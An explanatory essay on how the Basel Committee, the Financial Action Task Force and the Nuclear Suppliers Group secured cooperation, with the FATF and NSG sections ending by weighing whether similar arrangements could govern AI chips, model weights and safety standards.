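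The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* reports that core equity has grown 152 percent since 2011, from €1.2 trillion to €3.0 trillion. All the banks in its sample also met the rule requiring enough liquid assets to cover a month of withdrawals. The increase in equity can't all be due to the Committee, since investors also wanted safer banks after 2008 and several governments ran their own tests of how banks would cope with a recession. Banks came through the 2020 pandemic without a major failure, but governments were paying wages and guaranteeing loans, which protected banks as well as borrowers.

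The bank failures of March 2023 are more informative. Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed after it lost money on bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. American regulators had exempted banks of its size from the Basel liquidity rule and let them leave paper losses on many bonds out of their capital ratios. This supports the rules, since the bank failed in a member country that had chosen not to apply them to it. Credit Suisse is harder to explain that way, and its failure shows that high capital makes a run less likely but can't always prevent one. The Swiss bank reported a core equity ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, and less than three months later it needed a rescue because clients no longer trusted it.

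### The long delay over the final rules

Large banks may calculate risk weights with their own models, and before the crisis some models produced low numbers that benefited the banks. In 2017 the Committee agreed on the final Basel III rules to limit this. Under the rules' "output floor", a bank's own calculation can't go below 72.5 percent of the result from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must count 72.5, which raises its minimum core equity from 2.7 to about 3.3. Members were supposed to begin applying the rules in January 2022 but delayed this by a year because of the pandemic, with the floor rising in stages until 2028.

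Many members missed the new date too. The Basel Committee found that by the end of September 2025, the floor and the revised lending rules were in effect in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions, but the revised rules for trading in shares, bonds and derivatives were in effect in fewer than 40 percent. Much of the recent progress came from a single EU law that took effect in January 2025, because the EU and eight of its countries all count as members. The latest official figure, in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), is that about 75 percent of members had implemented the outstanding standards by March 2026 or would do so shortly. Using a stricter test, Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* finds that only about a third had every revised standard fully in force in September 2025.

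The United States was the most important absentee. In July 2023 its regulators proposed a version that would have raised large banks' core equity requirements by 16 percent. The banks paid for television advertisements against it and threatened to sue. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, offered to cut the increase to 9 percent for the largest banks, but the regulators never adopted that version either.

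In March 2026, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, brought new proposals to the Federal Reserve's board, which voted 6–1 to consult the public on them (Federal Reserve, 2026). Fed officials estimated that the proposals would reduce required core equity by $20 billion to $21 billion, before counting other planned cuts, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Barr, the only dissenter, thought the country could adopt Basel III without materially weakening its capital rules. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the text set no deadline. In June, large banks were still asking for changes, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

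The Basel standards are minimums, and American rules exceeded them in some respects, so lowering American requirements does not always break the agreement. The Basel Committee estimated in 2025 that the final rules would lower the minimum for large banks in the Americas by 1.7 percent, while raising it by 1.0 percent in Europe and 3.9 percent elsewhere. But the American delay made other members less willing to go ahead. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version to January 2027, and the Bank of England said it was waiting for clarity about American plans. The EU, whose banks compete with American ones for trading business, has twice delayed its trading rules by a year, according to JD Supra.

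In the repeated game, members punish a cheater by withdrawing their own cooperation. Britain and the EU did something similar with their delay, although they aimed to protect their banks. The delay left their own financial systems less protected and put little pressure on Washington. A government could instead restrict foreign banks from countries with weak rules, as American and British regulators threatened in 1987, but few governments would risk that with the United States.

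Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, has told the G20 that members have not fully carried out their agreed reforms, according to FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*. The UK was among the members that were late in carrying them out.

### Russia after 2022

Russia is the only member that the others have shut out over its conduct abroad. In March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its services and meetings. The Basel Committee did not expel Russia but has largely worked as if it were absent. The Committee's record of Russia's progress stops at September 2021, and Russia is missing from both timetables for the next round of grades, scheduled through 2030.

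Russia's suspension was a judgement about international rules, since the country had been no more democratic in 2021, when its officials were still taking part. The suspension also carried little risk for the other members, because sanctions had cut most large Russian banks off from Western finance and their failure would no longer do much damage abroad. Shutting out China would be far riskier. In October 2026, with American and Chinese regulators still among its members, the Basel Committee (2026) finished new measures against "window-dressing", in which the largest banks shrink temporarily at reporting dates to look less important and so avoid extra capital requirements.

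### Different values or strong bank lobbies?

Saudi Arabia began adopting the final rules in January 2023 and China in January 2024, both ahead of the United States, Britain and the EU. If differences in political values explained who broke the agreement, China and Saudi Arabia should have been among the last.

Bank lobbying explains the American case better. It also helps explain Europe's long transition periods, which the German banks' association, Bankenverband, is trying to extend. Its *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (2026) warns that borrowing will cost more as the temporary relief runs out. But lobbying does not explain every case. Australia and Canada each have a few very powerful banks, yet both adopted most of the final rules early, although Canada later stopped raising its output floor. India and Turkey, which had none of the revised standards fully in force in September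 2025, are late for other reasons. India already requires more core equity than the Committee does, so its delay may matter less than the American one.

Lobbying also depends on a country's political system, and democracy made this particular promise harder to keep. American banks can sue their regulator, advertise against it and appeal to Congress. The Chinese state controls the country's largest banks and the Communist Party chooses their leaders, so those banks can hardly campaign against a rule that the government wants.

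The breach was also easier to see because the Federal Reserve published its proposals, its vote and Barr's objections, so foreign regulators could work out what the changes would do. Baoshang lent to its owner for years before outsiders learned how large the loans were. The Committee's grades can reveal weak rules but not concealed loans. The International Monetary Fund examines how countries supervise their banks in practice, and members of the Board have agreed to these examinations, but they usually take place only once every five years.

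## The Financial Action Task Force: penalties that work across political systems

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money) and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Like the Basel Committee, it can't make law, and its members inspect and grade one another. But a country with a very bad grade can lose foreign loans and investment, because the FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls and banks everywhere read them.

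The G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, when they were worried about the profits of the cocaine trade. A launderer needs only one country with lax rules to get money into the banking system, so the G7 could not solve the problem alone. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists the other founders as the European Commission and eight rich countries. Two of the eight were Switzerland and Luxembourg, which belonged in the group because their famously secretive banks were part of the problem.

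The FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, along with Israel, Liechtenstein and twelve others. Russia passed a law against money laundering, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007, India in 2010 and Saudi Arabia in 2019. To be admitted, a country must matter to the world's financial system and do well enough in an inspection, but it does not have to be a democracy. The FATF is therefore based on shared interests, although the G7, a values-based group, founded it. A Chinese official was its president in 2019 and 2020, and an Indian official became vice-president in July 2026.

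The FATF has only about 40 members. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same rules, and the network covers more than 200 countries and territories.

### From the rules to the lists

The FATF's rules are 40 recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and finding out who really owns a company.

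Every few years, experts from other countries read a member's laws and visit for about two weeks to question officials, police and banks. They rate how well the laws meet each of the 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also rate how well the country achieves eleven results, such as convicting launderers and seizing criminal money, from "high" to "low". The other members debate the experts' report before they adopt it.

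A country with very poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. In the last round of inspections, the lowest rating on six of the eleven results was enough to start this process. If the country makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts the country on the grey list. The FATF updates both its lists every February, June and October.

| | Grey list | Blacklist |
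|---|---|---|
| Official name | Jurisdictions under increased monitoring | High-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action |
| Who is on it | Countries that have promised to fix their failings by a deadline | Countries with serious failings, which have usually not cooperated |
| What other countries should do | Take the listing into account when they judge risk | Make extra checks on all business; for the worst cases, take countermeasures |
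| Examples after October 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Vietnam | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |

Iran and North Korea face both extra checks and countermeasures, while Myanmar faces only the extra checks, according to a US Treasury notice reproduced in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The grey list has included both democracies and autocracies. The FATF removed South Africa and Nigeria from it in 2025 (FATF, 2025) and added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026).

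### Why banks turn a listing into a cost

The grey list does not require anyone to stop doing business with a country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 British law has required automatic extra checks only for countries on the blacklist, although businesses must still make extra checks wherever they find a high risk. The European Union is stricter, because it normally adds grey-listed countries to its own list, which binds its banks.

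Most of the cost comes from the caution of private banks. A small bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account at a larger bank with access to the American payment system. Suppose the larger bank earns $100,000 a year from such an account and spends $60,000 on checking the payments. If a listing doubles the cost of the checks, the account loses $20,000 a year, so the larger bank closes it, even if it doesn't suspect the small bank of anything.

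The larger bank also has to think about fines. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because it had let Mexican drug gangs launder money. Losing access to dollars is worse. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed cutting off ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, over money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks European authorities declared the bank failing.

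### How much a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which were added to the grey list in that period. A country with weak institutions is likely both to be listed and to put off investors, so they compared each country with its own record at other times instead of simply comparing listed countries with others. They used a machine learning method to select the other control variables from 2,842 candidates, built from data such as interest rates and credit ratings.

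Around the time of a listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower each quarter. The estimate covers the three quarters before and after each listing, and it falls to 4.8 percent with only one quarter on each side. It depends on few cases, since only 0.7 percent of the observations came from the time of a listing.

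Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. They tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks had already done during the inspection, which may explain part of the difference. They looked for a sudden change on the day of publication and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

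Kida and Paetzold review some earlier studies that found little or no effect. A study that counted payments through the SWIFT network found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer. So a listing probably costs a country money, but the two most careful estimates differ by a factor of three to six.

### More laws, but perhaps not less laundering

The fear of losing money has changed many laws. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent ten years later. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. The threat can work even if people exaggerate the cost. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, reports that in some countries businesses and civil society groups used the prospect of economic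 harm to press their governments to comply.

Some governments have also enforced the new laws. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2020 it jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai.

It is much harder to tell whether criminals now launder less money, because nobody can measure a secret activity well. The United Nations estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1 percent of it. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings do not show that laundering fell. The FATF has responded to such doubts by giving results more weight in the inspections it began publishing in 2025.

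Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested one of the rules in an experiment. They posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up companies that nobody could trace to their owners. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy foreign pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

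The FATF has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its inspectors gave the country the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American ones. Foreign banks need dollars, so they can't punish the United States for this by avoiding them.

### Monaco, from listing to removal

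Monaco, which has fewer than 40,000 residents and a large private banking industry, could not safely ignore the FATF. In January 2023 Moneyval, the regional body for much of Europe, published a critical inspection report on it. The government changed several laws over the following year, but not enough, and the FATF added Monaco to the grey list in June 2024, at the same meeting where it removed Turkey, according to Financial Institutions News (2024).

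Monaco's action plan focused mostly on results. Monaco had to punish firms that broke the rules, give its investigators and prosecutors more staff, and ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets. In June 2025 the European Commission put Monaco on the EU's list too, so banks in France and Italy had to make extra checks on customers from Monaco.

Tanti (2026) reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* that the FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval in June 2026, but inspectors still had to confirm them on site. That September, the authorities began large-scale checks of the biggest banks and asset managers, which The Moscow Times described as clearing wealthy Russians out of the banks. The FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October, 28 months after adding it. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory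 Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform.

Monaco gave up the discretion that had attracted many of its banks' customers. It is less clear where those customers took their money.

### Charities and critics

Governments can also use rules for tracing criminals' money to trace their opponents' money. After the September 2001 attacks, the FATF told countries to stop terrorists from using charities, which it called particularly vulnerable. By the time it dropped that description in 2016, many governments had passed broad laws on charities. The FATF now asks for restrictions only where there is a real risk.

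In December 2020, Turkey passed a law that was officially about weapons of mass destruction and cited the FATF's criticisms. The law let the interior minister suspend the leaders of charities under investigation for terrorism. Uganda froze the accounts of organisations preparing to monitor its 2021 election, saying they might be financing terrorism. Amnesty International closed its offices in India in 2020 after the government froze its accounts during a money-laundering investigation.

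The inspections catch only some of this. India received good ratings for its laws overall in 2024, but a poor one on the recommendation that covers charities. Russia did very well in its 2019 inspection. That same year, Russian investigators opened a money-laundering case against opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation and froze its accounts.

This is a drawback of leaving political values out of the conditions for membership. An interest-based group gives every member the same powers, and those powers are more dangerous where courts can't restrain the government. The FATF can reduce the harm by writing limits into its rules. In June 2026, for instance, it changed a recommendation so that sanctions against terrorists do not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). The change protects aid agencies but does little for a government's critics.

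### Russia's suspension

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members of the Task Force barred it from leadership posts and from inspecting other members. They suspended it on 24 February 2023, the first suspension of any member, according to the law firm Debevoise's note *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023).

The FATF (2023) statement mentioned cyberattacks and arms trading with countries under United Nations sanctions, but its main reason was the war. It said that Russia had violated the "commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect" behind the rules. This reason had little to do with how well Russian banks check their customers. Russia must still pay its dues and apply the recommendations, and it keeps its seat in the regional body for Eurasia.

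Ukraine wanted Russia on the blacklist as well. Brazil, China, India and South Africa resisted, according to RBC-Ukraine's *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering* (2025), which relays a report by Politico. Their resistance probably came more from trade than from political values, since Brazil, India and South Africa are democracies. The suspension did them almost no harm, but a listing would have made their own banks' business with Russia slower and more expensive. In 2018 China at first opposed the listing of Pakistan, a close partner, and then gave way, but it trades much more with Russia.

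The European Union therefore added Russia to its own list in December 2025. It found, among other failings, that Russia's financial intelligence agency was not independent. *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, predicted that banks in China, India and the United Arab Emirates would cut back their Russian business to protect their ties with European banks. It also predicted that Russia would look for other ways to pay, such as cryptocurrency.

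The suspension was still in force after the FATF's meeting in October 2026. The following month Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that 14 attempts to list Russia had all failed. According to *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, she said that Russia is preparing very seriously for its next inspection in 2028 because its trade with friendly countries depends on it. Russia still wants a good result even though it has lost its vote. The members gave up some influence over Russia by suspending it, but they kept most of their influence because they left the inspections and the threat of a listing in place.

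### Two proposals to copy the model for AI

Shlomit Wagman ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a FATF group on risk. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. She would start with a few norms on risks that most governments recognise and turn them into criteria about real-world outcomes. Panels of public and private experts would judge companies and states against these criteria. Those that met them would gain trust and access to markets, and the others would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that only a wider coalition, such as the G20, could make it last.

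Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, would start with the G7. At the Évian summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler says G7 leaders should accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. He cites the FATF as a precedent. He also credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after 2008, but the committee was already more than thirty years old by then. His examples of standards mostly concern competition, such as giving smaller developers access to computing power, so his plan would do less than Wagman's to prevent a disaster.

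AI safety inspectors could copy the FATF's ratings of countries' laws quite easily. They could check whether a government requires companies to test powerful models and report accidents, and whether it can stop a release. Rating how well those laws work would be much harder. FATF inspectors can count convictions and seizures, but there is no comparable count of disasters that safety rules prevented. AI safety inspectors would probably have to examine unreleased models, which companies guard from competitors and governments may guard from rivals. They would also have to work much faster than the FATF, whose current round of inspections will take almost six years, because leading AI companies release new models several times a year.

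Neither author explains who would impose the costs. In finance, thousands of banks impose them unprompted because they fear their own regulators. Something similar could happen in AI if governments made hospitals, banks and other customers responsible for checking that their models came from a country with adequate rules. Insurers might then charge more to cover customers who used other models. But some of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are Chinese, and anyone can download and run them without paying or asking the developer.

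The closest equivalent to the dollar is the supply of advanced AI chips. American companies design most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. A government that wants a large AI industry would have a strong reason to meet a standard if its supply of chips depended on doing so. But withholding chips would take effect more slowly than withholding dollars, because banks need dollars every day and chips keep working for years after delivery. Access to chips in foreign data centres is easier to withdraw, but losing it matters little to a country with enough chips of its own. China is also building its own chip industry, partly because the United States has already restricted which chips it can buy.

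The larger difficulty is that the penalty works poorly against powerful countries. The FATF has been most effective with places like Monaco, which need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them, and much less effective with the United States, which controls the dollar. In AI, most of the danger comes from the countries that are hardest to punish. When the G7 started the FATF in 1989, its members and their co-founders controlled most of the world's international banking. A G7 body for AI would lack a similar advantage because it would start without China.

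A body like the FATF could still do the narrower job of discouraging AI developers from moving abroad to escape limits. If the United States and China ever agree on limits for their own companies, developers could move to a country with cheap electricity and no rules, much as launderers look for a lax bank. Inspections and a grey list could make that country less attractive, especially if it had to import its chips. Both governments would have reason to support this, since a dangerous laboratory in a third country would threaten them both.

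## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: Cold War enemies limiting a dangerous technology

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them, but they worked together to keep other countries from building any. In 1975 they and five American allies formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an interest-based group with no treaty. Its members agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment.

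### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had provided the heavy water the reactor needed to run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, a system known as safeguards, but this reactor was not covered. Canada had agreed to supply it before the agency existed.

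Other buyers of reactors could now copy India. In a July 1974 paper included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), the State Department warned that the spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely and reduce American influence. Mark Hibbs explains in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) that the Soviet Union was concerned because of its experience with China. It had given China nuclear help from 1955 and stopped after growing alarmed at Mao Zedong's ambitions, but China still tested a bomb in 1964.

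The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required its members to insist on safeguards for nuclear exports, and a committee of exporters had listed the goods this covered. But the list left out technology such as designs and know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. If one country refuses a sale and another makes it, the buyer still gets the equipment and the first country loses the contract. So each exporter had a reason to restrain itself only if the others did too.

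According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, France was proposing to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany had agreed to sell sensitive technology to Brazil. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can be used in a bomb. The other way to make bomb material is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of its atoms that can sustain an explosion.

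### Seven exporters in London

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a small, discreet meeting of the main nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union, and the seven countries first met in London in April 1975. The seven chose members mainly for what those members could sell. When they expanded the group, they considered inviting Australia because it had uranium, but decided that they would then also have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

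The Soviet Union agreed within months to attend, but France took longer to persuade. It feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear powers against everyone else, and West Germany would not attend without France. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

France then used its veto on the most important question. Canada wanted exporters to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards. France would require safeguards only on the goods sold and anything the buyer made with them, so the buyer could still run a separate, uninspected programme. The 1975 guidelines followed the French position. In April 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed full-scope safeguards, according to a British file summarised in Nonproarchive's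 *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). Most delegations supported the proposal, but France did not.

France, a democratic ally of the United States, blocked a rule that the Soviet Union, the United States' main enemy, wanted. This does not show that the Soviet Union was more responsible, because it exported little nuclear equipment at the time and would have lost few contracts under the rule, whereas France stood to lose several.

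The superpowers acted on their shared interest. A former participant told Hibbs that they had agreed to "keep our politics out of the NSG". The Soviet government cracked down on officials in Ukraine after learning that they were shipping heavy water in quantities just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for safeguards. The United States pressed West Germany to close gaps in its export laws.

### Lists, inspections and notices of refusal

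The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments and two sets of guidelines, which it summarised for a conference on the NPT (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants | Goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as some machine tools |
| First agreed | 1975 | 1992 |
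| Main condition | Since 1992, a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards | The exporting government must license the sale and refuse it if the risk of diversion is too high |

The "trigger list" is so named because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. Under the guidelines, exporters should also show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even when the buyer accepts inspections.

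Members also tell one another when they refuse an export licence for something on the dual-use list. A buyer who can't get a machine tool from one country may try a company in another. The second country's government is supposed to consult the first before approving an essentially identical sale. The notices make undercutting easier to detect, which raises q in the earlier model of cooperation. They do little to punish it, because the guidelines are not legally binding and each member applies them through its own export laws. Any member can block a change under the consensus rule, so governments seldom have to accept a rule they intend to break.

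### What the group stopped and what it missed

France dropped its sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but the West German deal with Brazil went ahead. The group deserves only part of the credit for the cancellations, because its rules did not apply to existing contracts and the United States pressed France and the buyers directly.

Pakistan then took the other route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and obtained designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He could order ordinary-looking parts from European companies and assemble them in Pakistan, so he did not need to buy whole centrifuges.

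*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) uses British archives to show how little the group did to keep centrifuge equipment from Pakistan. By 1976 Britain suspected that Pakistan wanted inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Factories use them to run motors, but certain high-frequency models can drive centrifuges. The group had never agreed on controls for such goods, and it stopped meeting after September 1977, partly because France still rejected full-scope safeguards. Britain restricted its own exports and asked other Western governments, one at a time, to do the same. It was wary of approaching the Soviet Union, fearing that the Soviets would use the issue to build closer ties with Pakistan. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

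The full group did not meet again until March 1991, just after the Gulf War, when Western governments were discovering how much foreign equipment had gone into Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Iraq had signed the NPT and accepted inspections of the sites it declared, while buying dual-use goods for sites it had not declared. In 1992 the group adopted the dual-use list, the notices of refusal and full-scope safeguards. The old veto was gone because France had decided to join the NPT. Stewart concludes that the group became a working system only then, 17 years after its first meeting.

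Only three countries, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, have built their first nuclear weapons since 1975, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Many officials in the 1960s had expected far more. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to export controls, because the NPT and American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also gave countries reasons not to build a bomb. The controls probably slowed some programmes by making parts harder to find, but they could not stop a determined government.

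### An exemption for India

The 1992 rules barred most nuclear sales to India, which had never joined the NPT and would not open its military sites to inspectors. Russia still planned to sell India reactors under a 1988 agreement, and in 2001 it shipped fuel for an Indian power plant, claiming a safety exception. Nearly all the other members thought these sales broke the guidelines.

In 2005 the United States asked for an exception for India. President George W. Bush's administration argued that India was a responsible democracy that had not passed its nuclear technology to others. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to accept safeguards on the civilian ones. In September 2008, after American diplomats pressed several reluctant governments, the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.

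Democracy was a weak explanation for this decision. Israel, another democracy outside the treaty, got no exemption. Russia supported India's exemption, while democracies including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand criticized it. Hibbs gives more weight to strategy and trade, noting that some American strategists openly said the deal would help offset China's power, and that the American, French and Russian nuclear industries wanted to sell reactors to India. The United States first considered setting criteria for India to meet, but then joined France and Russia in insisting on an exception for India alone.

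Once the strongest members had bent a rule for a partner, they had less standing to object when China, a rival, did the same. China had joined the group in 2004 while building reactors in Pakistan, and in 2010 it announced two more there. It said an older agreement covered them but never showed the other members a contract. Russia had also failed to show one for its sales to India.

India then applied to join the group. Supporters thought the group needed every country with advanced nuclear technology, while opponents did not want to reward a country that had stayed outside the NPT. At a meeting in Seoul in June 2016, China blocked India's bid and insisted that new members have signed the treaty. Other members shared this principle, but China also had its rivalry with India to consider. It had earlier linked India's membership to its own exclusion from a similar group on missile technology.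 Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later, but India was still not admitted. In June 2026 India was still collecting promises of support, most recently from Slovakia, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

The members found it much easier to agree on which goods were dangerous than on which countries deserved special treatment. Decisions about goods affected all buyers alike, but special treatment for India changed the balance of power between China and the United States.

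### Russia and the United States since 2022

Russia still belongs to the group, although the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia over Ukraine. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the group's members could not agree on a public statement after their annual meetings in 2022 and 2023. The members did agree in 2023 on new controls for making heavy water, and in 2025 they updated the entry for turboexpanders, which are turbines that chill gases such as hydrogen and helium. The European Union drafted a statement on Ukraine to hold in reserve for the group's March 2026 meeting, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU contingency Statement on Ukraine for 63rd Consultative Group Meeting* (2026).

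These were small, technical changes that required the members to give up little. In June 2026 SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reported that Russia was using its seats in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two similar groups to veto additions to their lists. The groups have survived partly because proposals to replace them have won little support.

American policy has strained the rules in a different way. In 2011 the United States led the group in tightening its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. But in July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium to 20 percent without accepting the IAEA's most intrusive inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). The Saudi crown prince has said that his country would get a nuclear weapon if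 Iran did.

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent or so that weapons normally use. Natural uranium contains about 138 unwanted atoms for each useful one, and enrichment to 20 percent removes all but four of them.

### Could a similar group control AI?

Several writers have compared AI chips to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that both are essential inputs that are hard to make, so governments can try to control who gets them. It cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the NSG's list. By that measure, the most advanced AI chips should be easier to control, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. American and Chinese leaders also share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons.

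*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries outside it, and names the NSG among its precedents. The agreement would build on the controls the United States introduced in October 2022, largely to keep such chips from countries that are not its allies. Those controls are less like the NSG than like CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc. French officials said in the 1970s that they did not want a nuclear CoCom. A chip agreement would resemble the NSG only if China could join it and help write the rules. Newer supply groups such as the American-led Pax Silica do not offer China that role.

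The comparison is weaker for software. A country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which take years and large factories to make. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are much closer to a finished product. Anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far fewer chips than training required. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Encryption may be a better guide. *Mind the Gap* (2024) recalls that the United States tightly controlled exports of strong encryption but liberalised them after a long debate. It argues that controls on AI need to cover training data as well.

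Private companies also have more freedom in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor maker needs a government licence to export and can't hide a shipment that fills several cargo ships, but an AI developer can publish a model's weights online without permission. Governments could require a licence for that too, but if only the United States did so, users could download Chinese models instead. Licensing would therefore be a natural subject for the US-China talks on AI.

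Even a successful supplier group would cover only part of the danger. The NSG limits what its members sell, and its original guidelines applied only to sales to countries without nuclear weapons. They did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any warheads. A similar group for AI could slow the spread of dangerous models to other countries, but it would do nothing about an accident at a leading developer in a supplier country.

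It would also provoke the complaint that France foresaw. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting* (Lamola, 2025), South Africa's foreign minister told the group not to impose "unwarranted restrictions" on developing countries. China, itself an NSG member, has sponsored three United Nations resolutions since 2021 on access to peaceful technology, which gave critics of export controls a new forum, according to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025). The NPT at least promises help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up the bomb, and an AI group would probably have to offer something similar, such as access to safe models or computing power.

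The pace of nuclear rule-making may be the hardest feature to copy for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that nuclear rules developed over decades in response to crises, and recommends that governments act on AI before weights become widely available. When nuclear exporters tightened their rules in 1992, the change could still have an effect because Iraq and other buyers needed new parts. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a later agreement can't take back the copies.

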